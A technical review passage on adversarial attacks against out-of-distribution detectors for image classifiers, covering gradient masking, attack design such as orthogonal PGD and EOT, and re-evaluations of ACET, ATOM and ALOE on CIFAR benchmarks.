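Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran the backtracking PGD on each network starting from the best images that their attacks had found on all the other networks. An image that one network scores highly may well lie in a region where another network's score is not flat, even if no simple change to the original image reaches that region.

Transferred starts mattered most for CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), a training method closely related to outlier exposure. Outlier exposure minimises the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities for an OOD image, while CEDA minimises the logarithm of the highest probability. Both losses are lowest when the probabilities are equal, and the two methods usually perform about equally well on unaltered images. But without transferred starts, CEDA looked much more robust than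 it was. Bitterwolf and colleagues don't quantify the difference, but they were surprised that outlier exposure behaved so differently.

Even under the full attack, CEDA scored well above outlier exposure. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers at a radius of 0.01, the adversarial AUROC was 25.7% for CEDA and 3.7% for outlier exposure. Both figures are upper bounds on the worst-case AUROC, so some of CEDA's lead may come from masking that the attack did not overcome. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some of their adversarial AUROCs may still be too high.

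Meinke and colleagues do not mention transferred starts, but they added Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps a change if the score improves. They allowed 5,000 score evaluations (queries) per image. This attack can help where the gradient is misleading, but it still needs the score to change. In the 784-pixel example, a patch has to cover more than two thirds of the black image before the score rises above 0, so a search with smaller patches has no basis for choosing which changes to keep.

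For each image, both groups kept the highest score that any attack found. If one attack gets two of four images past the detector and another attack gets the other two past it, each has a success rate of 50%, but an adversary who can run both succeeds on all four. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-image result instead of the success rate of the best single attack.

The full procedure takes a lot of computation. In Meinke and colleagues' CIFAR tests, Auto-PGD takes 2,500 gradient steps per image, backtracking PGD from seven starts takes another 1,400, and Square Attack adds 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues used ten steps to attack ODIN. Using the more thorough attack, Meinke and colleagues found that two published detectors, ACET and ATOM, were much less robust than ATOM's developers had claimed.

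### Scores based on feature distance

Some detectors, such as the one based on the Mahalanobis score, use distances between features instead of the classifier's probabilities. Write φ(x) for an image's internal features, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within a class. The score is

M(x) = − min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

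It is highest, at zero, when the features are exactly at a class centre. The attacker should maximise M itself. If c is the nearest class, the gradient is

∇M(x) = −2 Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels.

An attack on the label can make this score worse. For example, a network might have a single feature, with the "dog" centre at 2 and a "dog" logit that keeps rising as the feature increases. An attacker who maximises the probability of "dog" might push the feature to 10. The classifier then assigns "dog" a probability close to 1, but the Mahalanobis detector rejects the image because the feature is 8 units from the centre.

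Plain distance is also a poor substitute for M, because the score gives more weight to features that vary little within a class. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01, and an OOD image differs from the class centre by 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 9/1 + 0.25/0.01 = 34. If the adversary can shift one feature by 0.5, shifting the first lowers this distance to 31.25, while shifting the second lowers it to 9. An attack that minimised plain squared distance would shift the first feature, because that reduces the plain squared distance by 2.75 rather than 0.25.

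*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that had looked robust because of this kind of mismatch. The classifier was trained to pull its outputs for each class towards a fixed target vector, and it chose roughly the class with the nearest vector. Attacks that maximised the usual cross-entropy loss had failed. Tramèr and his co-authors instead optimised the distances to the target vectors directly, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% at a radius of 0.031. The defence used distances in much the same way as an OOD detector, though it was not one itself.

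The attacker must also decide which class to aim for. The formula for M uses whichever centre is currently nearest, which may not be the easiest to reach. An OOD image belongs to no class, so it has no obvious target. Meinke and colleagues suggest that this is why the confidence of GOOD networks is hard to maximise. The attacker can instead run a separate attack for each class and keep the best result. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a defence with one detector per class. The defence's developers had tried to fool all the detectors at once, although an image only has to fool the detector for its predicted class. Attacking the classes one at a time lowered the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

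Another approach is to copy the features of a real image. The attacker chooses an in-distribution image x* and searches for an alteration x′ of the OOD image that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(x*)‖²

In a feature adversary attack, the attacker alters an image so that its features copy those of another. If the features match exactly, every score computed from them alone will be the same for both images. The attacker does not need the score's derivative, which helps if the detector looks up nearest neighbours or applies a complicated rule. Copying also avoids features that are suspiciously close to a class centre, which the detector might check for. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against several detectors of adversarial examples.

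An attack usually cannot match features exactly within a small perturbation radius. A detector may also use features from several layers, and two images with the same features in a late layer can still differ in an earlier one. Matching an early layer would make all later layers match too, but early features are closer to the pixels, so they are probably harder to match.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 49.5% for the Mahalanobis score with only the OOD images altered. This figure is an upper bound, since running a separate attack for each class might lower it.

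### Two goals at once

An adversary may need a particular label as well as the detector's acceptance. With the maximum softmax confidence, the two goals coincide, because raising the probability of "dog" to 99% gives the image both the label and a high score. If the score comes from somewhere else, the goals can conflict. The usual attack then maximises a weighted sum,

(label objective) + λ · (detector objective)

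As the TriScore results showed, the success of such an attack can depend heavily on λ.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues argue that the weighted sum often leads to what they call perturbation waste, in which the attack keeps improving one objective after meeting it and uses up the permitted change before meeting the other. A value of λ that suits the end of the search may also be wrong at the beginning, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

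They propose two alternatives. In selective PGD, each step follows only one gradient. If the classifier does not yet return the chosen label, the step follows the label gradient, and otherwise it follows the detector gradient. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo much of the previous one. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part. With a for the label gradient and b for the detector gradient, both pointing towards what the adversary wants, a label step follows

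a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

This direction is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves the detector score almost unchanged. A detector step does the same with a and b swapped.

If a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, a small label step in selective PGD improves the label objective by 1 unit and worsens the detector objective by 0.8. A detector step does the reverse, so after one step of each kind, both objectives have improved by only 0.2. For orthogonal PGD, the formula gives a label direction of (0.36, 0.48), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The matching detector direction is (0, 1). Each step improves its own objective by 0.6 and leaves the other unchanged. After one step of each kind, both objectives have improved by 0.6, three times as much as with selective PGD.

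Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors of adversarial examples. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training and checks for traces of them. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with another that receives a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often an attack at a radius of 0.01 both produced a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped detection, with the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

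| Detector | Attack in the original evaluation | Selective PGD | Orthogonal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

At a radius of 0.031, orthogonal PGD succeeded on every image against all four detectors. At the smaller radius, neither method was always better. Selective PGD succeeded more than twice as often against Dense Layer Analysis, but against the honeypot defence, with the threshold set to reject 50% of unaltered images, orthogonal PGD had a success rate of 93%, compared with 50.5% for selective PGD. The steganalysis result is less direct evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues tested their own simplified reimplementation of that defence.

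None of these four systems is an OOD detector, and all the attacks started from in-distribution images. The same conflict can arise when an adversary wants an OOD image both to receive a particular label and to pass a separate detector. An adversary who only needs the OOD image to be accepted has a single objective and can use ordinary PGD on the detector's score.

### Random components

Some defences add noise to the image or to the network each time they process an input, so the same image gets a different score and a different gradient on every run. The attacker's answer is to average over the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If r stands for the random choices, the attack aims to raise the average score and estimates its gradient from n runs:

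∇ E[s(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i ∇s(x, r_i)

Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel value is 0.1, and each run adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign from one run is then correct 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and averaging 400 runs gives it 98% of the time. If each run adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, a single run gives the correct sign 84% of the time, so standard PGD may work without averaging. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Preprocessing Defenses* reports that most defences of this kind have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

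The attacker should also rescore the final image with fresh randomness, because the detector will make new random choices when it processes that image. An attack that keeps the highest score from hundreds of noisy evaluations will tend to pick an image that scored high once by chance.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier that mixes each input with randomly chosen other images and averages its predictions. The defence's developers had averaged the results of several non-adaptive attacks, which did not account for the random mixing. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients at every step of the attack, which lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the network without mixing.

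Another defence in the same study compared the logits of an image with those of a noisy copy and rejected the image if they differed too much. Its developers had averaged over the noise in their own attacks, but those attacks produced images that were either more or less sensitive to noise than natural ones. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the adversarial image's logits match those of a natural image from another class, which lowered the defence's accuracy to 17% at a radius of 8/255. When they also averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 0%.

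Averaging can help against a defence with no randomness if its score changes abruptly. One network in the study kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image could change which ones it kept. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image, and their attack reduced the network's accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

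### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and broke every one. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but these were often borrowed from earlier work on other defences or aimed at an objective that did not match the attacker's goal. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, had been run on four of these defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors.

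They offer an informal rule that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, a network could be flat at every starting point on a published list and still give high scores to images elsewhere in the permitted region. This can happen unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained against one attack may learn to mask its gradients from that attack, so testing it with the same attack is likely to overestimate its robustness.

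Sometimes the attack only needs better settings. One defence, an ensemble of varied networks, was originally tested with several similar attacks, each run for ten steps with a step size of one tenth of the radius. At a radius of 0.01, Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size, to 10% by taking 250 steps, and to 7% by repeating the attack three times on each image. A different kind of attack on the remaining images lowered it to 0%. They saw no sign that this defence masked its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, a check that would probably have exposed the problem.

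### Signs of masking and their limits

Athalye and colleagues described how defences that mask their gradients tend to behave, and other researchers now use five of these signs as a test:

1. An attack with a single step succeeds more often than one with many steps.
2. An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed.
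4. Random sampling finds harmful images where a gradient-based attack finds none.
5. A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign means that an attack has failed to use an advantage. If there is no limit on how much an image can be changed, for instance, an adversary can replace an OOD image with a photograph of a dog that the detector accepts, so an attack that still fails has missed an obvious solution. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide cases where only the weaker attack succeeds. For random sampling, they suggest trying at least 10,000 noise patterns per image.

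One of the thirteen defences reportedly had nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, which is large enough for an adversary to turn every image into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues recognised this as a sign of masking, and their attack lowered the defence's accuracy at a radius of 0.031 from 57% to 5%.

The absence of all five signs proves much less. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They show that a defence can pass all five checks even though masking is the main source of its apparent robustness, which is a counterexample to the common practice of treating the checks as a sufficient test. Randomness also weakens one of the checks directly, because gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised models, as Carlini and colleagues note.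 They also warn that passing their own, longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

A detector without any randomness can pass the five checks too. One example scores the black image of 784 pixels with max(0, m − 0.2), as before, and accepts anything that scores above 0.05. An adversary can get the image accepted at any radius above 0.25 by raising every pixel equally. PGD from a uniformly random start fails until the radius passes 0.4, because the average of the starting image is only half the radius. At a radius of 0.3, single-step attacks, random sampling and a random search with small patches also fail. PGD begins to succeed at larger radii, and always succeeds with no limit. The detector therefore passes all five checks, although it is vulnerable at 0.3. Starting PGD with every pixel moved towards grey would reveal the vulnerability, and an image transferred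 from another network might too.

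## Published models attacked again: ACET and ATOM

ACET and ATOM are training methods meant to keep a detector's score low throughout the neighbourhood of an OOD image. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained networks with both methods, reported how well they withstood attack at a radius of 8/255, and released them. Meinke and colleagues later attacked four of the released networks at a radius of 0.01, about a third as large, and three failed. The attacks used the original weights, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain the failures.

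### Training on the worst alteration found

ACET stands for adversarial confidence enhancing training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proposed it as an improvement on CEDA, which lowered the confidence on noise images but could leave the network very confident about slightly altered versions of them. ACET therefore trains on the worst alteration it can find. Its loss is

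(average of −log p_y(x) over in-distribution images x with label y) + λ · (average of max_u log max_k p_k(u) over OOD images z)

where u ranges over all alterations of z within the radius. At each training step, PGD searches for the alteration with the highest confidence, and the weights then change to lower the confidence there. At the next step PGD searches again, against the changed network. PGD may miss the true maximum, so, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, this kind of training comes with no guarantee.

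Hein and colleagues used only noise as OOD training data. They made half of it by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred the results and stretched them to the full brightness range. The radius was 0.3, and PGD took 40 steps in training and 200 in testing.

Chen and colleagues trained the ACET networks they released with a different version of the method. They replaced the noise with photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset collected from the web, and reduced the radius to 8/255. PGD took five steps of 2/255 from a random start. They attacked only half of each batch so that the network would also learn from unaltered outliers. All the ACET results below are for this version or for later networks trained with the same code.

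### Choosing harder outliers

ATOM stands for adversarial training with informative outlier mining. It gives a classifier with K classes one extra output for OOD inputs. If p_{K+1}(x) is the probability of this extra class, the detector score is

s(x) = 1 − p_{K+1}(x)

Like ACET, ATOM trains on alterations found by PGD, which here searches for the alteration with the lowest p_{K+1}.

ATOM's other new element is how it picks outliers. Chen and colleagues observed that after some training a network easily recognises most randomly chosen outliers, so further training on them hardly moves the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs. In each pass through the training data, ATOM therefore draws 400,000 candidates, scores them without altering them, and ranks them by how in-distribution they look, highest first. It skips the top fraction q and trains on the next 100,000.

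The hardest outliers can be harmful, because Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images and training on them as outliers would teach the network to reject its own classes. For CIFAR-10, q was 0.125, so ATOM skipped the 50,000 hardest candidates. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, q was 0.5, so ATOM skipped 200,000.

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about outlier mining. It assumes that in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and that the detector accepts everything within some distance of a centre point. Under these and some further assumptions, selecting outliers near the boundary reduces the number of in-distribution examples needed to locate the centre, and the resulting detector has a low error rate even under attack. With 3,072 pixel values and one choice of margin, the number of examples needed falls from about 413 to 55, ignoring constants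 and logarithms. The theorem does not certify the networks they trained, because a DenseNet trained on photographs is not a detector of this kind, so the evidence for their robustness is entirely experimental.

### What the original tests found

Chen and colleagues attacked only the OOD images, using 40 steps of PGD from a random start. Each step moved a pixel value by 1/255. They also ran a stronger version with 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the AUROC at a radius of 8/255, averaged over six OOD test sets.

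| Network | No attack | 40 steps | 100 steps, five restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 99.20% | 88.94% | 83.78% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 97.67% | 78.05% | 76.29% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 93.06% | 88.03% | 82.32% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 89.29% | 59.45% | 48.77% |

For comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary outlier exposure fell to 0.34% under the 40-step attack. Meinke and colleagues describe the published claims as near perfect, which is too strong for these averages but fits some of the individual test sets. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 ATOM network had an AUROC of about 99.6% on house numbers but 68.44% on iSUN, a set of resized scene photographs.

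The attack on ATOM lowered the probability of the extra class, which is the right objective for that detector. The attack on ACET was less well matched, because it maximised the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's probabilities, while the detector uses the highest probability as its confidence score. Suppose one alteration to an image gives a logit of 15 to one class and 0 to the other nine, and another gives 20 to two classes and 0 to the other eight. The confidence is almost 100% for the first and 50% for the second, but the cross-entropy is 13.5 for the first and about 16.7 for the second. Maximising the cross-entropy therefore selects the second alteration, which the detector is more likely to reject.

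### The attack on the released networks

Meinke and colleagues ran their full combination of attacks, with varied starting points and a gradient-free search, directly on each detector's score. They used 1,000 OOD images from each source, or 300 for classroom photographs. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC before and after an attack of radius 0.01. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 networks.

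| Network | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 14.4% | 99.6% → 8.6% | 99.7% → 40.0% | 99.6% → 18.8% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% → 80.5% | 95.3% → 87.6% | 98.9% → 95.0% | 99.9% → 98.3% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% → 0.2% | 93.6% → 0.2% | 97.5% → 9.3% | 98.5% → 15.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% → 0.2% | 90.2% → 0.0% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 92.9% → 0.3% |

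Only the CIFAR-10 ACET network withstood the attacks, losing between 2 and 11 points. Its classification accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 95.2% for ATOM.

The other three did little better than a network with no adversarial training. Under the same attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure scored 6.0%, 0.4%, 15.2% and 11.3% on the four test sets. ATOM scored higher on each, but still far below chance on three and somewhat below chance on the fourth. On CIFAR-100, the ACET network did worse than outlier exposure on all four.

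These failures are more damaging to the original claims because they occur at a smaller radius. Every alteration allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 8/255, so the worst-case AUROC can be no higher at 8/255 than at 0.01. Both sets of tests include house numbers, so their results on that dataset can be compared directly.

| Network | Original attack, radius 8/255 | Later attack, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
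| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | about 99.6% | 8.6% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 69.42% | 87.6% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 93.68% | 0.2% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 86.86% | 0.0% |

The two groups sampled different house-number images, but their AUROCs without an attack agree to within about 0.3 points, so sampling can't explain gaps this large. For three of the networks, the original attack missed almost all of the vulnerability. The two results are in the expected order only for the CIFAR-10 ACET network, where the AUROC is lower at the larger radius.

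That network's claim at 8/255 has not had the same scrutiny. Meinke and colleagues tested the released networks only at 0.01, and robustness at a smaller radius does not imply robustness at a larger one. Even by the original figures, the network detected poorly at 8/255, with an FPR95 of 76.66% under the 100-step attack.

### Signs of masking in the original results

The original tables contained hints that PGD was getting stuck. On house numbers, the CIFAR-100 ATOM network had the same AUROC (93.68%) and FPR95 (37.78%) with and without the attack. The CIFAR-10 ATOM network also scored about 99.6% on house numbers in both cases. The later attack found harmful alterations in a much smaller region, so the matching figures were the result of a failed search, not of a robust network whose score was flat throughout the permitted region.

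The original attack also became stronger with more computation. Going from 40 steps to 100 steps with five restarts lowered ATOM's average by more than five points on both datasets. Chen and colleagues concluded that ATOM still outperformed ACET, which was true under that attack. But the drop also means that the 40-step search had not converged, and the experiment does not show that the 100-step search had.

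A test that combined two kinds of alteration also gave an odd result. The adversary first tried 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image, such as blurred or noisy ones, kept the version that the detector scored as most in-distribution, and then ran PGD from there. On resized photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, the CIFAR-10 ATOM network had an AUROC of 71.84% under PGD alone and 75.18% under the combined attack, so PGD was less successful when it started from a more promising image. This is possible because the two attacks search different regions, but it suggests that the outcome depended heavily on where PGD started.

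Unlike the attack on ODIN, the attack on ATOM used the right objective, so the likely problem is the search itself. This suggests gradient masking. Training against PGD can make a network's gradients less useful to PGD, and the original test used the same kind of PGD as the training, only with more steps.

The same problem affects the evidence for outlier mining. When Chen and colleagues trained on randomly chosen outliers instead, the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.94% to 68.64%. They presented this difference as the benefit of choosing harder outliers, but the 88.94% was a large overestimate on at least one test set, so the difference may partly reflect different amounts of gradient masking in the networks. They also used attacked images to choose q, which could have favoured a setting that produced masking.

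### The methods retrained

Meinke and colleagues also used the original ATOM and ACET code to train new networks of a different type, ResNet18, at a radius of 0.01. The outliers came from OpenImages, another large photograph collection, because Tiny Images' creators had withdrawn it over offensive labels. Each cell below gives the adversarial AUROC at a radius of 0.01, then at 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
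|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 21.7%, 1.3% | 24.1%, 1.5% | 20.1%, 0.2% | 73.2%, 9.6% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 4.0%, 1.1% | 4.6%, 1.1% | 3.7%, 0.8% | 40.2%, 3.8% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 68.3% | 50.3%, 10.4% | 67.0%, 15.2% | 75.6%, 23.0% | 80.7%, 23.5% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 73.0% | 1.4%, 1.4% | 0.7%, 0.7% | 2.6%, 2.6% | 12.8%, 3.8% |

These results are almost the reverse of those for the released networks. ACET on CIFAR-10, which had held up under attack before, fell to about 4% on the three sets of photographs, while ATOM on CIFAR-100 scored between 50% and 81% after failing earlier.

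ATOM sacrificed accuracy for this, classifying 68.3% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network of the same type. Its AUROC also would not translate into much protection in use, because its FPR95 under attack was between 86.0% and 99.6%, depending on the test set.

None of the four networks withstood the larger radius, which is about three times the one they were trained for.

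### Why the results vary so much

Meinke and colleagues report that training with ACET or ATOM is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness. If a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by hiding its gradients, small differences between runs might determine which happens. That would explain why the same method can give an AUROC of 87.6% in one network and 4.6% in another. But the released and retrained networks also differ in architecture, outliers and training radius, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of chance.

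The size of that effect is unknown. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with fixed random seeds. Meinke and colleagues repeated training five times for some networks, but not for ACET or ATOM. The original results look erratic across values of q. On attacked validation images, ATOM's FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 22.08% at q = 0, 5.42% at 0.125, 19.28% at 0.25, 9.80% at 0.5 and 13.40% at 0.75. One run per setting is not enough to tell how much of this variation comes from q, chance or masking.

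The choice of test images matters about as much as the choice of method. Two of the test sets in Meinke and colleagues' study come from LSUN, one made by cropping small patches from the scenes and the other by shrinking them. The retrained CIFAR-10 ACET network had an adversarial AUROC of 2.5% on the cropped patches and 91.3% on the shrunken scenes. For ATOM the figures were 12.1% and 98.4%. The photographs come from the same source, so the networks may be responding to traces left by the resizing rather than to the photographs' content.

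Averages don't show this kind of variation. In the original tests, the CIFAR-100 ACET network averaged 59.45%, including 95.35% on cropped LSUN patches and 18.64% on shrunken LSUN scenes.

The retrained CIFAR-10 networks also performed poorly under attack on held-out images from OpenImages, the source of their training outliers. ATOM scored 22.3% and ACET scored 5.6%. One would expect a method that trains on attacked outliers to do best on images of the same kind.

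### How far to trust the new attacks

The people who ran the new attacks had a stake in the results. Their paper introduces a competing detector, ProoD, and looks better if earlier methods fail. Two of its three authors, Hein and Bitterwolf, had also helped create ACET, and the only released network to withstand the attacks was an ACET network. But they broke the other ACET network more thoroughly than either ATOM network.

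These interests hardly matter for the three broken networks, because anyone with the released weights can run the network on the altered images an attack produces and see the score.

The retrained networks are weaker evidence, because researchers who retrain a competitor's method may not find the settings that suit it. Chen and colleagues found that the best q was 0 when the outliers were cropped ImageNet pictures, but 0.125 or 0.5 when they came from Tiny Images. The retraining of ATOM on CIFAR-10 also seems to have gone badly. Without any attack, the network had an AUROC of 73.4% on held-out OpenImages pictures, compared with 99.7% for a network trained with outlier exposure on the same collection. Because the retrained network did poorly even on unaltered images of the kind it trained on, it is a poor guide to what ATOM can do, and the case against ATOM rests mainly on the released weights.

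The scores that stayed high under attack may still overstate robustness, because they are only upper bounds on the worst-case AUROC. Meinke and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated attack could well lower the scores of ACET and ATOM networks further. This applies to both the retrained CIFAR-100 ATOM network and the released CIFAR-10 ACET network. The ACET network withstood a much harder test than its original one, run by people with a reason to break it, which is some evidence of robustness, but it still has no certificate in their results.

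Later papers mostly criticise the two methods on other grounds. *HALO* (2025), which introduces another robust detector, notes that ACET and ATOM defend only OOD inputs, so attacks can still make in-distribution inputs look OOD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues make the same point about ATOM. Neither method was built to resist such attacks, so this criticism does not bear on whether they meet their own claims. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also compared ATOM with their own detector at a radius of 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD. ATOM had averaged 82% to 84% against an attack of about that strength in the original tests, so PGD with more steps is not enough to check this detector.

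One of ATOM's original claims is largely unaffected by gradient masking because it rests on a separate test that requires no gradients. In that test, the adversary could only choose among the 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image. The CIFAR-10 ATOM network had an average AUROC of 95.29%, compared with 90.66% for outlier exposure and 88.43% for ACET. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's AUROC was 71.96% and its FPR95 was 93.15%. Meinke and colleagues tested only capped pixel changes, so their attacks do not affect these results.

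## Comparative tests of many detectors, and the defences that followed

Meinke and colleagues needed a large set of attacks on a few networks to break ATOM. A comparative test instead runs one standard attack on many detectors. It examines each detector less thoroughly but still exposes the ones that are easy to break. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran such a test in 2022, concluded that almost all earlier detectors do worse than chance under attack, and proposed a detector of their own. Other defences with high reported figures have followed.

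### One attack on 26 detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked every detector end to end, using the gradient of the detector's own score with respect to the pixels, computed through the whole network. Against each earlier detector, they ran ten steps of PGD from one random start, with a main radius of 8/255. The in-distribution images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The AUROCs are averages over eight OOD datasets, including handwritten digits, scenes, birds and flowers.

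Most of the detectors combined one of six networks with one of four scores. The networks were:

- ViT, a vision transformer with no defence
- AT, trained adversarially, so that it learned from in-distribution images altered to fool it
- HAT (helper-based adversarial training), a variant that gives up less accuracy
- OSAD, the open-set adversarial defence
- AOE, which adds unaltered outliers to adversarial training
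- ALOE, which adds altered outliers

The scores were the softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis score, a relative Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, and OpenMax, which recalibrates the class probabilities. These scores accounted for 24 of the detectors, and the other two were versions of OpenGAN, whose discriminator is trained to distinguish real in-distribution data from a generator's fakes.

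The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the softmax confidence at a radius of 8/255, by which inputs the adversary alters.

| Network | None | In-distribution only | OOD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| AT | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| OSAD | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| AOE | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
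| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |

None of the 26 detectors reached 50% when both kinds of input were altered. HAT with OpenMax did best on CIFAR-10, at 41.5%, and HAT with the Mahalanobis score did best on CIFAR-100, at 36.3%.

The finding is less sweeping under other threat models. With only one kind of input altered, HAT stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10 with all four scores. With both kinds altered at half the radius (4/255), seven of the 26 detectors exceeded 50% on CIFAR-10 and one did on CIFAR-100. Azizmalayeri and colleagues write in an appendix that altering only one kind is "more reasonable in practice", and that they included the other test, which produced their most striking result, to show how the scores shift.

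### What "worse than chance" means under attack

If a detector's AUROC falls below 50% under attack, reversing it to accept what it rejects would not help. The reversed ViT detector would have an AUROC of 2.5% on unaltered images, and an adversary who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

Chance is also an odd baseline, because a program that gives every image the same score detects nothing but would get 50%, more than any of the 26 detectors got in the two-sided test.

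A detector with a very low two-sided AUROC can still work at some thresholds. In the earlier example, an in-distribution input scores 0.6, an OOD input scores 0.4, and an adversary can shift either score by 0.15. Altering both brings the OOD input up to 0.55 and the in-distribution input down to 0.45, so if all inputs were like these, the AUROC would be 0%. But with a threshold of 0.57, the detector still accepts every unaltered in-distribution input and rejects every OOD input, altered or not. It also rejects altered in-distribution inputs. A threshold of 0.43 would accept those but also accept altered OOD inputs, and no threshold protects against both kinds of attack.

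The column for OOD inputs alone is therefore the relevant one for an operator who only needs to keep OOD inputs out. Several defences do better there, but still not well, and ALOE's 53.8% is close to guessing.

### ALOE and the radius it was built for

ALOE stands for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure. Chen and colleagues proposed it in the same paper in which they attacked ODIN. Its training loss is

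(average of max −log p_y(x′) over in-distribution images x with label y) + λ · (average of max −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z′) over OOD images z)

where x′ and z′ range over all permitted alterations and K is the number of classes. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second teaches the network to spread its probability evenly on outliers even after an attack. ACET and ATOM alter only outliers during training, so ALOE is the natural candidate for a test in which the adversary alters both.

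With both kinds of input altered, ALOE averaged 28.7%, but it scored 51.6% on LSUN, 50.4% on iSUN, and between 19% and 23% on each of the other six datasets. LSUN and iSUN are also the sets where its AUROC without an attack was above 98%. ACET and ATOM networks had also done unusually well on shrunken scene photographs, possibly because of traces left by resizing.

ALOE's developers had tested it at 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained it for 8/255 and attacked it within that radius. Their result shows that the method does not provide robustness at 8/255, but it does not refute the original claim about 1/255. The case against OSAD is more direct, because its developers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

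### Sixteen detectors and an attack on the classifier

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier, including ODIN, the softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score. All four of their attacks targeted the classifier. PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had a radius of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Masked PGD can change one small patch of the image by any amount.

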